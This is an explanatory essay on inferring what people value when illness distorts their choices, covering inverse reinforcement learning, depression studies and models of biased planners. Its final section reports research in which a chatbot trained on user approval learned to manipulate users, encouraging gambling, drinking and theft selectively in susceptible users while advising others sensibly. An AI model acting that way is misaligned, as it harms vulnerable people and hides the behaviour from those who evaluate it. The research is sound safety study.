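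Even if he is right, one rival explanation is hard to rule out. The plausible explanation is that the person loves parties but dread keeps them at home. The rival reverses the sign of every reward and has the planner reverse the signs again before it chooses. In this version the person hates parties but behaves exactly the same, and the program is longer by two minus signs. Since adding two more minus signs would undo the change, simplicity gives no principled reason to prefer either version. Which one is shorter may depend on the programming language rather than on the person.

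### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem assumes that the observer knows everything about the person's behaviour and surroundings, but it places no limits on the planner, and its result depends mostly on that lack of limits. An observer who assumes noisy rationality gets a definite answer about how much the person prefers staying in, but the theorem shows that this answer comes partly from the assumption.

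Experiments can still count against a particular planner, as the test of blocking in rats did against Redish's model of addiction. But someone who believes more generally that addiction disrupts the link between values and action can replace Redish's planner with another.

An observer can rule out the contrary explanation only with a normative assumption, such as that people seldom aim for what they want least. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from facts alone. They note that people constantly judge one another to be irrational and often agree, and infer that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. But in one study they cite, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another, people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and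 some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Agreement is probably weakest about illness. People agree that a man who drinks petrol by mistake didn't want petrol, but psychiatrists, patients and philosophers still disagree about a woman with anorexia who says she wants to be thin.

A weaker assumption than rationality may be enough in easy cases. In the discussion below *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, an informal version of the argument, a reader proposes assuming only that people learn from experience. A toddler offered a cupcake or a cricket might eat the cricket and cry. If the toddler reliably takes the cupcake and smiles by the fiftieth time, we can infer that they prefer the cupcake. This assumption is sensible but still normative, and it can fail when someone is ill. The woman who avoids the street where someone robbed her never gets the experience that would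 teach her it is safe. Someone with an addiction may take the drug more reliably every month and regret it more.

The theorem also doesn't cover evidence from inside the head. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with Bob. She has a strong hand, he is betting confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to him, have judged from his manner that he has the better hand, and want to flatter him by losing. Her action is the same in both cases, but the mental steps behind it are different. Someone who could observe those steps and knew what each one meant could tell which she wanted. Brain scans rarely make that meaning clear. For example, it is unclear what the weaker response to social rewards means in adults who were abused as children.

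### Caring less and choosing more erratically

Psychiatrists meet the same difficulty in models far simpler than a whole person. In the simplest learning model, someone starts by expecting nothing from an option and updates after each try:

new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × (ρ × reward − old expectation).

They then choose by the noisy-rationality formula, which multiplies each expectation by β. Suppose Anna has β = 2 and ρ = 1, while Ben has β = 1 and ρ = 2. Both have a learning rate of 0.5, and both try an option that gives 1 point each time. Anna expects 0.5 after one try and 0.75 after two. Ben expects 1 and then 1.5. But β times the expectation is 1 and then 1.5 for both, so each would choose this option over an untried one 73% of the time after one try and 82% after two.

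Their choices would also match after any other series of rewards. Doubling ρ doubles every expectation and halving β cancels the effect, so only the product β × ρ affects behaviour. A nonzero starting expectation helps an observer tell β and ρ apart only if the observer knows its value, because an unknown starting point can be scaled in the same way.

If depression halves this product, the patient may care half as much about rewards, or may care as much as ever but choose less consistently. A value learner that assumed lower reward sensitivity would infer that the patient no longer values an evening with friends much. If it assumed lower choice consistency, it would infer that the patient still wants to go.

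The learning rate is easier to separate. If an option always gives a reward of 1, Anna's expectation ends up near 1, and the learning rate affects only how soon it gets there. In a short experiment, though, slow learning and low reward sensitivity can look much alike.

### What studies of depression have found

*Mapping anhedonia onto reinforcement learning* (Huys, Pizzagalli and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed six experiments in which 313 people completed 392 sessions. For a tenth of a second, the volunteers saw a cartoon face with a mouth either 11.5 or 13 millimetres long, and they then said which length it was. Correct answers earned money 75% of the time for one length and 30% for the other. Nobody told the volunteers about this difference, but most people come to favour the answer that pays more often when they aren't sure what they saw.

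Depression and anhedonia lowered ρ more than the learning rate. A single low dose of pramipexole, a dopamine agonist, did the opposite in healthy volunteers, so the method can distinguish the two. But the model had no separate β, so more erratic choices would also have lowered the estimate of ρ. *Challenging the negative learning bias hypothesis of depression* cites the same study as evidence that depressed people's decisions are more variable.

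Pulcu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Depression is associated with reduced outcome sensitivity*, used a different task. On each of 80 turns, volunteers chose one of two shapes, then saw how much each would have won and lost them, up to £1 either way. The 40 people with current depression were less sensitive to both wins and losses than 39 people who had recovered from depression and 40 who had never had it. Learning rates were about the same in all three groups. The difference in sensitivity was clear only in the fitted model, and a simpler comparison of choices fell short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Pulcu and colleagues say that their sensitivity measure is mathematically identical to β and that their results can't show which of the two had changed.

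Guo, Zeng and Wang (2024), in *A Semiparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach to Characterize Decision Making*, allowed the effect of reward on choice to follow a curve instead of a straight line. They applied the model to data from the face task and again found that depressed and healthy people had similar learning rates but different reward sensitivity. The curve makes the model more realistic, but a flatter curve could still mean either that rewards matter less to a person or that their choices are more erratic.

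The largest of these studies used response times as well as choices. Cheng, Moser and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning and Decision Making in Depression in Adolescents and Young Adults*, gave the face task to 726 people aged 13 to 31. In their model, a person decides when the evidence for one of two answers reaches a threshold. Experience of rewards can move the starting point closer to the better-rewarded answer, or make evidence for it build up faster. Learning moved the starting point less in 121 people with depression than in 275 people with no psychiatric history (p = 0.01). The two groups did not differ significantly in learning rate or in the effect of reward on the build-up of evidence.

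This result suggests that depressed people may learn what pays but be less drawn to it before they have seen the face. If they simply cared less about money, both effects of reward should have been weaker. However, when Cheng and colleagues simulated people with known values for these effects, the model's estimates correlated only moderately with the true values (about 0.5), so the model could have missed a difference.

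Pike and Robinson (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in Patients With Mood and Anxiety Disorders vs Control Individuals*, combined 27 studies with 3,085 participants, of whom 1,242 were patients. A conventional meta-analysis found that β was about a fifth of a standard deviation lower in patients, with no reliable difference in learning rates. Because the studies had used different tasks and models, the researchers also used each study's model to simulate how its participants would have played five standard games, then fitted a common set of models to the simulated choices. With this new method, the difference in β almost disappeared (0.003 standard deviations), but patients learned slightly faster from punishment (0.107).

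The simulated result is more fragile than its margin of error suggests. The range for punishment learning is only 0.107 to 0.108 because a computer can simulate any number of choices, but the number of real patients stays the same. Pike and Robinson also report that their method was worse at recovering differences in sensitivity, and that the difference in β grew when they allowed for study quality. Neville, Mendl and colleagues (2023), in *A primer on the use of computational modelling to investigate affective states*, point out that the meta-analysis pooled anxiety with mood disorders, which is another reason for the conflict with Huys and colleagues.

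Other studies fit neither account well. In *Reinforcement Learning Disruptions in Individuals With Depression and Sensitivity to Symptom Change*, depressed people with worse anhedonia learned more slowly about rewards but were more sensitive to them. *Anhedonic Traits Do Not Impair Performance in a 3-Arm Bandit Task* found that people with more anhedonia learned normally. *Anhedonia and Anxious Arousal Are Associated With Distinct Expectations* reports that people with more anhedonia began a task expecting its rules to change less, a difference in belief.

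On balance, the evidence favours a modest fall in β × ρ during depression over a change in the learning rate. Most of these studies can't distinguish a fall in β from a fall in ρ.

### Testing the same person twice

A value model for one patient also needs estimates that stay roughly the same when nothing important has changed. Mkrtchian, Valton and Roiser (2023), in *Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters*, had 50 healthy adults play a game with four slot machines twice, two weeks apart. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between the sessions was 0.52 for sensitivity to wins and 0.60 for the learning rate for wins. At 0.52, someone one standard deviation below average in the first session will on average be about half a standard deviation below it in the second. The figures rose to 0.68 and 0.71 when the researchers analysed both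 sessions in one model. A person's own estimates also predicted their later choices better than other people's estimates did.

Other tasks have been less reliable. *Reliability of gamified reinforcement learning in densely sampled longitudinal assessments* tested people many times and found agreement of 0.34 for reward sensitivity and 0.23 for the learning rate for wins. In *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research*, average sensitivity to reward and punishment almost tripled within three days as people got used to the task. A clinician who gave patients a drug on the first day could easily have mistaken that rise for a recovery. *Approach-avoidance reinforcement learning as a translational and computational model of anxiety-related avoidance* retested 57 people after at least ten days. Most measures agreed fairly well, but the learning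 rate for punishment had a correlation of −0.45, so people who scored high the first time tended to score low the second.

Some of this instability may reflect real changes in the person, since poor sleep or a mild infection can change how much effort a reward seems to be worth. But an observer with data from one session can't tell a lasting trait from a temporary state. Estimates this unstable can reveal an average difference between large groups, but they are a poor basis for correcting what one person appears to want.

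### Data that would separate the views

Better experiments can resolve some of these ambiguities. If researchers tell people exactly what each option pays, nobody has to learn anything, so slow learning can't explain the result. To separate β from ρ, they also need to set rewards against something else, such as effort. In the earlier model, where an offer is worth ρ × reward − κ × effort, the percentages of offers that three people with κ = 2 would accept are:

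| Apples for 5 units of effort | Well (β = 1, ρ = 1) | More erratic (β = 0.5, ρ = 1) | Cares less about apples (β = 1, ρ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12% | 27% | 3% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% | 12% |
| 12 | 88% | 73% | 40% |

The erratic person accepts more of the bad offers and fewer of the good ones, but still accepts half the offers of ten apples. The person who cares less about apples accepts fewer offers of every size. But someone who cares half as much about apples and also minds effort half as much makes the same choices as the erratic person, so general apathy and erratic choice look the same. The patients studied by Pulcu and colleagues, who responded less to both wins and losses, could have had either.

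*Computational phenotyping of brain-behavior dynamics underlying approach-avoidance conflict in major depressive disorder* (Pedersen, Ironside and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment of roughly this kind. The researchers offered 18 women with depression and 24 without it points that came with an unpleasant picture and sound. Coloured bars showed the number of points and how unpleasant the picture would be. The researchers also used response times to estimate how cautiously each group decided. The number of points influenced the depressed women less, and this was still true six months later among the 10 patients and 17 others who returned. This is better evidence of reduced reward sensitivity than the learning tasks provide, but the study was small and the follow-up used some of the same women.

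Raising the stakes can distinguish between other kinds of error. Under noisy rationality with β = 1, someone picks the worse of two options 27% of the time when they differ by 1 unit, but only 5% of the time when they differ by 3. A student whose attention drifts on one turn in ten will keep making mistakes however high the stakes are. Raising the stakes can't separate β from ρ, though, because it only multiplies the product of the two.

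An observer can test whether expectations are responsible by changing them. If the woman who was robbed sees trustworthy figures showing that the short street is safe and starts to use it, her avoidance came from what she expected. If she believes the figures and still takes the river path, she may enjoy the river, or fear may be keeping her off the street, and someone would have to ask her which. Asking can also help distinguish apathy from erratic choice, since an apathetic person will probably say that neither option mattered, while an erratic one may wish they had chosen differently. People can misreport their feelings, as Caplan stresses, but even an imperfect report can be evidence for one explanation over another.

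Researchers can compare a person's behaviour before and after treatment, but that comparison doesn't show what has changed in the person. *Neurocomputational training to boost reward learning and sensitivity in anhedonic individuals* reports that β, which it calls a measure of reward maximisation, rose by 1.13 after the real training and by 0.23 after a sham version. The training may have made people's choices more consistent or made rewards matter more to them, and either change would have produced the same rise.

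### Disagreements that no data would settle

With enough of this evidence, an observer could learn what a person expects, what they enjoy, how much resisting an urge hurts them and what they say about it when well. That would settle much of the argument between the five views in a particular case, but not which of those facts determine what the person values.

*Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* illustrates the remaining ambiguity with a machine that keeps pressing one button until someone outside flips a switch, and then keeps pressing another. Even if we know its whole program, we can describe its values in three ways. It may want to press the first button, in which case the switch overrides that desire, like forced brain surgery. It may want to press the second, in which case the switch frees it from a constraint, like an escape from tiresome social duties. Or the switch may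 change which button it enjoys pressing. One reader objected that the machine has no more values than a retractable pen, which also behaves differently after someone presses a button.

The objection holds for the machine, but people do have values, and a drug can act on them as the switch acts on the machine. Doctors might say that the Parkinson's drug has overridden the man's dislike of gambling, freed him from inhibitions, or changed what he enjoys. Suppose he approves of gambling whenever he takes the drug and is appalled by it whenever he doesn't. People could agree on these facts and still disagree about whether an assistant should book him a night at the casino.

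## How a value model can correct for illness

Anyone who builds a value model has to choose a planner before estimating a person's values, and that choice requires an assumption about how illness affects the person. For the person who accepts four invitations out of ten, the choice of planner can change the estimate severalfold.

### The invitations case in numbers

Let v be how much the person values a good evening with friends, p the chance they expect of having one, ρ their reward sensitivity and c the effort of going. If a bad evening and an evening at home are both worth 0, going out is worth

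p × ρ × v − c.

With β = 1, as before, a 40% acceptance rate puts the value of going out at about −0.41. Suppose that eight evenings in ten really do go well. An observer who takes the choices at face value sets p = 0.8, ρ = 1 and c = 1, solves 0.8 × v − 1 = −0.41 and gets v ≈ 0.74. But illness may have lowered the person's expectations, made going out harder or dulled their enjoyment, and each possibility gives a different answer:

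| What illness has changed | Inferred v | What going out is worth tonight, at the true odds | What an assistant should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.74 | −0.41 | Accept the refusals |
| The person expects only two good evenings in ten (p = 0.2) | 2.97 | 1.38 | Show them how past evenings went |
| Going out takes twice the effort (c = 2) | 1.99 | −0.41 | Offer a lift, or suggest that friends visit |
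| Rewards count half as much (ρ = 0.5) | 1.49 | −0.41 | Not press them tonight, and help them find treatment if they want it |

The person is making a mistake only in the case where their expectations are too low. If they learned the true odds, they would accept about 80% of invitations. In the other three cases, an assistant that talked them into going would on average leave them worse off that evening. It could still help by changing the circumstances. They would accept about 64% of invitations if the extra effort disappeared, and about 55% if their enjoyment recovered.

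Assuming that the person chooses erratically lowers the estimate instead. With β = 0.5 and nothing else changed, v falls to 0.24, because a person who chooses that erratically must dislike going out more to refuse it so often. Corrections also multiply, so if illness had lowered p, raised c and halved ρ together, v would be about 16, more than twenty times the face-value estimate. Someone who corrected for every effect of depression they had read about could end up with an absurdly high estimate of how much this person likes dinner parties.

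In *Opening Burton's Clock*, Bennett and Niv (2026) compare this problem to a clock that runs slow. Many faults could be responsible, and checking the time seldom shows which one is.

### Inferring values and biases together

An observer can keep several explanations and use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each. Suppose the four explanations in the table start at 25% each. The 40% acceptance rate doesn't change these probabilities, since every explanation predicts it. The assistant then shows the person their own diary, in which eight of the last ten evenings went well, and they accept eight of the next ten invitations. If low expectations were the problem, the diary should have raised their acceptance rate to 80%. Under the other three explanations, the rate should have stayed at 40%. Eight acceptances are about 28 times as likely at the higher rate, so the probability of low expectations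 rises from 25% to 90%. If they had accepted only four, it would have fallen below 1%. Both results assume that the person believed the diary and that nothing else changed.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, used this approach to infer a person's values, beliefs, impatience and consistency together. They modelled impatience with hyperbolic discounting, which values an outcome d days away at 1 ÷ (1 + k × d) of its full value. With k = 1, $100 today counts as 100 and $110 tomorrow as only 55, so the person takes the $100. Thirty days earlier, the same payments count as about 3.2 and 3.4, so the person plans to wait for the $110 but changes their mind when the day comes.

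In their examples, Alice sets off for lunch at a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Beth takes a longer route to the café that avoids the shop. Alice's behaviour makes sense if she slightly prefers the café but doesn't foresee the temptation, and Beth's makes sense if she does foresee it, like the drinker who walks home the long way to avoid a pub. But Beth may instead have been heading for a noodle shop on that route without knowing it was closed. The program considers many combinations of values, beliefs and biases, and gives more weight to those that make the observed route more likely.

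In one example, someone eats at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once, taking the detour on the day they reach the café. A model without impatience implies that they prefer doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' model gives a 59% probability that they prefer the café, because the detour would be odd for someone who just liked doughnuts. Of 50 people shown the same three walks, 54% thought the person preferred the café, which is too close to an even split to show that people generally reason this way. In an earlier test, 120 people who already had evidence that the walker liked the café gave the highest ratings to explanations involving temptation.

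Checking a program's conclusions against people's judgements is reasonable when the subject is someone's choice of lunch, but less so when it is illness. Many onlookers would call a depressed person lazy, and a program that agreed with them would be making the same mistake. Evans and colleagues wanted later work to find a better standard than human opinion.

### Changing one part of the planning equation

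To correct for a wider range of biases, it helps to start with what perfect planning would look like. The standard description is the Bellman equation:

value of a situation = the highest value, over all available actions, of the average of [reward now + γ × value of the next situation].

The average weights each possible next situation by its probability, and γ discounts later rewards, as before. Suppose accepting an invitation brings no reward today but leads to an evening worth 1.38 tomorrow, and γ = 0.9. Accepting is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1.38 ≈ 1.24, and declining is worth 0, so having the invitation is worth 1.24. For longer plans, a computer starts with a guess at the value of every situation and applies the equation repeatedly until the values stop changing.

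Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, created biased planners by changing one part of this equation at a time. They were studying ordinary biases, but several of the changes resemble symptoms described by psychiatrists:

| Part of the equation | Change | Symptom it could represent |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the best action | Better actions are only more likely | Erratic choice |
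| Probabilities | Bad outcomes seem too likely | Pessimism |
| Probabilities | Every possible outcome seems equally likely, whatever the person does | Helplessness |
| Reward now | Losses count for more than gains | Strong sensitivity to punishment |
| Weight on later rewards | The person looks only a few steps ahead | Choosing relief now over health later |

A value model can represent pessimism by multiplying the probability of each outcome by exp(ω × its value), where ω is negative, and then rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If a good evening is worth 2.97 and a bad one 0, ω ≈ −0.93 turns a true 80% chance of a good evening into an expected 20%. If a good evening is worth only 1, the same ω gives 61%, so the person is more pessimistic about evenings that matter more to them.

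Chan and colleagues then simulated people with each bias, tried to infer what they wanted, and were surprised to find that bias sometimes helped. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way under all four, so the observer gave the true one a probability of about 25%, no better than a guess. A driver who planned only three steps ahead sometimes swerved off the road to overtake when they cared a lot about speed, which raised the typical probability of the true reward function to about 50%. Illness might occasionally help in the same way. A woman with severe fatigue who can manage one outing a week, and always spends it with her sister, reveals more about her priorities than a healthy woman who sees everybody. But an observer can learn more from biased behaviour only with an accurate model of the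 bias.

### Models with two systems

Some choices involve a conflict between an urge and a goal. Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, represents each with its own reward function. System 1 is fast and automatic, and system 2 is slow and deliberate. Overriding system 1 takes effort, in proportion to how much system 1 reward the person gives up:

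value of an option = system 2's reward − ψ × (system 1's reward for its favourite option − its reward for this one).

Suppose a dieter can have a doughnut or a kale smoothie. System 1 rates the doughnut at 1 and the kale at 0, while system 2 rates them at −1 and 1. Choosing the doughnut is worth −1 and choosing the kale 1 − ψ, so the dieter chooses the kale if ψ is below 2. If the dieter chooses today what to eat tomorrow, system 1 discounts the doughnut heavily, which makes it easier to resist. With daily discount factors of 0.6 for system 1 and 0.99 for system 2, the threshold rises to 2 × 0.99 ÷ 0.6 = 3.3. A dieter with ψ = 3 therefore eats a doughnut today and orders kale for tomorrow.

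Peysakhovich simulated a dieter walking around a grid that contained both foods. The dieter ate the doughnut when they started near it, but detoured around it to reach the kale when they started further away. An ordinary model of a rational person inferred that the dieter liked doughnuts, because nothing else in the model could explain eating one. An assistant using that model would bring more doughnuts. A model with the right pair of systems correctly inferred that only system 1 rated the doughnut highly.

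A model's accuracy can also depend on whether it assumes that system 1's forecasts allow for system 2 stepping in later. The model that assumed they do still ranked the foods correctly for a dieter whose system 1 forecasts did not. The model that assumed they don't failed as badly as the rational model when the dieter's forecasts did.

This approach fits the woman with OCD who washes her hands for the thirteenth time and wishes she could stop. It also fits the invitations case if the extra unit of effort comes from overriding dread, which again gives v = 1.99. But the method identifies a person's real goals only because it counts system 2's reward as the true one, an assumption that Peysakhovich states openly. For someone with anorexia, the urge to eat may belong to system 1 and the considered wish to be thin to system 2, in which case an assistant that made the same assumption would help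 them starve.

### Learning the bias from examples

All of these methods require someone to specify the possible biases in advance. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. A system that wrongly attributed the missed deadline to impatience might conclude that the student enjoys writing all night. It could then delete the unfinished paper so that the student could write it again.

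Researchers have tried to learn the planner from data. In one version, the planner is a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and predicts where a person will go. The researchers first train it on tasks where they already know what the person wants, adjusting the network until it reproduces the person's behaviour. They then hold the network fixed and adjust the reward function until the predictions match the person's behaviour on a new task. A second version doesn't need known rewards. It starts with a network that imitates a perfect planner, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together.

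Shah and colleagues tested both versions on 12 kinds of simulated people, including short-sighted, overconfident and erratic ones. They measured how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect if it used the inferred reward function:

| Method | Average share of the available reward |
|---|---|
| Assume a perfect planner | 67.0% |
| Assume noisy rationality | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
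| Learn without known rewards, starting from a perfect planner | 86.4% |
| Learn without known rewards or that starting point | 2.6% |

The last result shows the practical effect of the theorem that behaviour alone cannot identify values. Without known rewards, the method worked only when it started from the assumption that people plan almost perfectly, and that assumption is most doubtful in serious illness. The method's flexible neural network was also less precise than an exact planning model. For a simulated person with no bias, the network recovered 86.9% of the reward and the exact model recovered 98.1%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. However, the exact model recovered only 8.7% when the same simulated person chose erratically.

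Later work has largely solved their test problem. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without modelling the planner. The network did almost as well as possible for every kind of simulated person in the earlier test. In another test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and carry it to a target, but the demonstrations only gestured towards the target without picking anything up. A robot trained on the inferred rewards closed 82% of the distance to the target, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards.

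Their results also suggest that consistent mistakes are easier to correct than random ones. When the simulated demonstrator always reached for the wrong place in the same way, the network learned the pattern and used it to infer the right place. Similarly, someone who always avoids exactly what they care about may be easier to understand than someone who chooses erratically, if the training data include people like them.

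Those data would be hard to get, because training the network takes many examples of behaviour paired with the rewards behind it. On the robot task, with demonstrations that aimed at the wrong place, the result fell from 78% to 2% when the number of training tasks was cut from 1,280 to 80 and the labelled situations in each from 10,000 to 100. A simulation supplies the true rewards automatically, but for patients someone would have to find out what they really value. Chan and colleagues had already pointed out that researchers who get this wrong would never notice, because they would be checking the model against their own mistake. The network also relies on new behaviour coming from the same mixture of people and states as the training data, which is not true of someone who falls ill afterwards.

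*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes a method that needs less information about how people make mistakes. For each of several imperfect people, the method finds every reward function compatible with their behaviour and a given level of imperfection, then keeps only the functions that are compatible with everyone's behaviour. If one person's choices allow a value between 0.5 and 3 and another's allow one between 1.5 and 4, the answer lies between 1.5 and 3. The same method could combine one person's behaviour from good and bad weeks, if we assume that their values stay the same and can say how far their choices fall short of optimal in each.

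### Evidence from words and other values

What people say about their choices can help too. "It'll be awful" suggests low expectations, "I can't face getting dressed" suggests effort, and "I don't care either way" suggests that rewards matter less to them. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) built an assistant that infers people's goals from both their words and their actions. For each plan a person might have for reaching a goal, it uses a language model to estimate how likely they would be to give a particular instruction. In simulated tasks involving locked doors and household chores, it inferred goals more accurately than systems that used only words or only actions.

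The language model would also have to estimate how illness affects what a person says. Someone who says "I'm busy" may be hiding dread or telling the truth. If the model were trained only on data from healthy people, it could misinterpret a depressed person's words as badly as a model that assumes rationality misinterprets their behaviour.

A person's other values can be evidence too. de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, imagines Ben taking a tin of anchovies from a shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have picked up the wrong tin. If we already know that he hates anchovies, a mistake becomes more likely. He proposes calculating the value of an outcome as

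its value in itself + the difference it makes to the other things the person values.

Suppose keeping a friendship is worth 10 points more to someone than losing it, and accepting an invitation raises the chance of keeping it from 90% to 95%. That adds 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points to the value of going. A depressed person who thinks the friendship is already over would see no such benefit, even if they care about it as much as ever. An observer could therefore learn about their values from how they talk about the friend as well as from how often they go out. De Font-Reaulx offers this as a theory and reports no test. He also leaves open whether an AI system should help someone smoke if they want to only because they wrongly believe it is harmless.

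### When the model of the person is wrong

A correction for illness can be wrong, and a wrong model can be worse than no model. Suppose a person values a good evening at 2.97, and an observer starts with even odds on whether that value is 0.74 or 2.97. The person expects only two good evenings in ten, but the observer assumes the person knows the true odds. After the person accepts four of ten invitations, the observer gives the true value a probability of only 2%. After another ten invitations with the same result, that probability falls to 0.05%. More data makes the observer more confident in the wrong value, and a guess between the two would have been more accurate.

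In simulations, Chan and colleagues found that treating a biased person as noisily rational could do worse than ignoring their behaviour entirely. A model with the right kind of bias often did better than one that assumed noisy rationality, even when it got the bias's strength wrong. Modelling someone as short-sighted also helped, even when the model used the wrong mathematical form for it. So a rough correction can be useful if it identifies the right process.

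Schwarzer and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate (2022) on when it is safe to assume noisy rationality. With enough data, an observer who makes this assumption will identify the right actions only if the person takes the best action more often than any other. If the person who refuses six invitations out of ten would be better off going, they don't meet this condition.

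Even tiny errors in the model can cause huge errors in the inferred values, as Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. Where actions vary continuously, like the pressure on a pedal, they show how to construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose values are far from the inferred ones. However, the construction places the differences between the person and the model at exactly the actions the observer saw, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

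They also prove a more hopeful result. Under a condition called strong log-concavity,

average squared error in the inferred values ≤ (2 ÷ k) × average difference between the person's real behaviour and the model's predictions.

The constant k is larger when behaviour responds more sharply to a change in values. If k = 0.5 and the difference is 0.02, the average squared error is at most 0.08, so a typical error is below about 0.28. Improving the model lowers this limit. Roughly, the condition means that if changing values in one direction makes an option less attractive, changing them further in that direction can't make it attractive again.

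Dread can break this condition. The pessimist with ω ≈ −0.93 expects an evening to go worse the more it matters. As v rises from 0.96 to about 1.8, the share of invitations they accept rises from 40% to 44%. Beyond that, dread grows faster than the attraction of going, and the share falls back to 40% by v = 2.97. Even an observer who knew everything about this person's pessimism couldn't tell from a 40% acceptance rate whether they cared a little about the evening or a great deal.

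The results of Hong and colleagues' own experiments were consistent with the limit. They simulated people who misjudged how the world worked, didn't plan far enough ahead or were still learning, and the inferred values became more accurate as the model of these people improved. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft down to a landing pad. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before reaching the pad. As the researchers made their model more like the real players, they could infer more accurately where the players were trying to land. But they combined all ten into one average player, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work for an individual.

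### Tests on patients

None of these experiments tested whether a correction recovers what patients value. Chan and colleagues, Peysakhovich, Shah and colleagues, and Schwarzer and colleagues used only simulated people. Evans and colleagues asked real people to interpret invented walks, and Hong and colleagues recorded real players, but neither team studied illness.

Researchers have fitted some of the same kinds of model to patients, as Guo, Zeng and Wang did with the cartoon-face task. In such studies, the researchers set the payment for each answer and estimate how strongly people respond to the money. This can reveal a difference in β × ρ, but it doesn't test whether a model can infer what a patient wants in the rest of their life.

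Estimates for a single patient also need to be stable. In a study of psychosis, *Test–Retest Reliability of Computational Parameters Versus Manifest Behavior for Decisional Flexibility*, Ragland, Silverstein and colleagues describe this stability as essential for clinical use but understudied.

Researchers could test these methods directly by recording what people choose while depressed and having each method estimate what those people value. After recovery, the researchers could check which estimates best matched people's new choices and considered judgement. The test would take months, and some people wouldn't recover. It would also treat judgement after recovery as the right standard, which not all the other views of illness support.

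### Health as a hidden, changing state

Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that earlier methods for learning from imperfect people, including the one by Evans and colleagues, assume that a person's policy stays the same. Many illnesses come and go, so a better model would let the planner change while identifying what stays constant.

In a simple version, the person is either well or ill each week, and the observer can't see which. Each state has its own expectations, effort, reward sensitivity and choice consistency, but v is the same in both. Suppose the person accepts 80% of invitations when well and 40% when ill, and has a 10% chance of switching state each week. The observer starts with even odds. After one refusal, the probability that the person is ill is

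0.5 × 0.6 ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 75%.

After a second refusal in the same week, the probability that the person is ill rises to 90%. By the following week it falls to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, because the person may have recovered. The observer could also use information about sleep, movement or mood to update these figures.

Over many months, the observer can estimate v mainly from the good weeks. If the person knows the true odds when well and going out takes 1 unit of effort, an 80% acceptance rate gives v ≈ 3. The bad weeks then show how much illness has changed the planner. During those weeks, the person may expect only two good evenings in ten, going out may take 2.8 units of effort, or rewards may count for a quarter as much as usual. The estimate of v is the same in all three cases, but the assistant needs to know which is true before it can help.

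This works only because the model makes the normative assumption that values stay the same when health changes. If illness had instead cut v from 3 to about 0.75, the person would have accepted just as many invitations. The choices depend only on ρ × v, so nobody can tell from them which of the two has fallen. Because it holds v constant, the model would keep booking French restaurants for the woman with frontotemporal dementia who had come to prefer fast food. A designer could let v differ between states and penalise large differences, but would still have to decide how heavy the penalty should be.

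The model also can't identify which state is healthy. It might find that someone with bipolar disorder has months of accepting every invitation and months of accepting few, but not whether the more social months are mania or good health. It could misclassify a busy month at work as an illness, since people go out less in both. For someone with lifelong ADHD, it may find only one state.

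## Who may correct for illness, and what AI systems do with unwell users' feedback

Suppose the person who accepts four invitations out of ten asks a chatbot to write each refusal, and gives it a thumbs up whenever it agrees that they deserve a quiet night in. A developer who trains the chatbot on such ratings will make it more likely to write excuses, for this person and for everyone else. If the person is unwell, the developer might want to discount the ratings, and the chatbot might do better to ask whether they would like to go. But someone would first have to decide that the person is unwell, usually based only on what they typed.

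### Training on simulated users' approval

Unlike the paid contractors who rated answers for InstructGPT, users rate answers for free. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in training a chatbot on its users' approval. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated each conversation from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as a thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as a thumbs down. They trained the chatbot to produce more replies like the first group and fewer like the second, then repeated the process.

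In one setting, users described a problem such as gambling, drinking or violence, and gave high ratings to replies that encouraged it. The chatbot learned to give such replies within a few rounds of training. In one example, a pharmacist with a lottery habit considers selling medicine from her pharmacy to buy more tickets. The trained chatbot calls the plan clever and advises her to watch the inventory closely.

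Most real users wouldn't reward such a reply, so Williams and colleagues repeated the experiment with only 2% of users rewarding it. The chatbot had notes on each user, which described the 2% as gullible or too dependent on it. It learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users and went on giving everyone else sensible advice. When the two groups' notes differed only in favourite colour, it learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the people who liked red. When it started with identical information about both groups, it had to use the conversation to distinguish them. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others.

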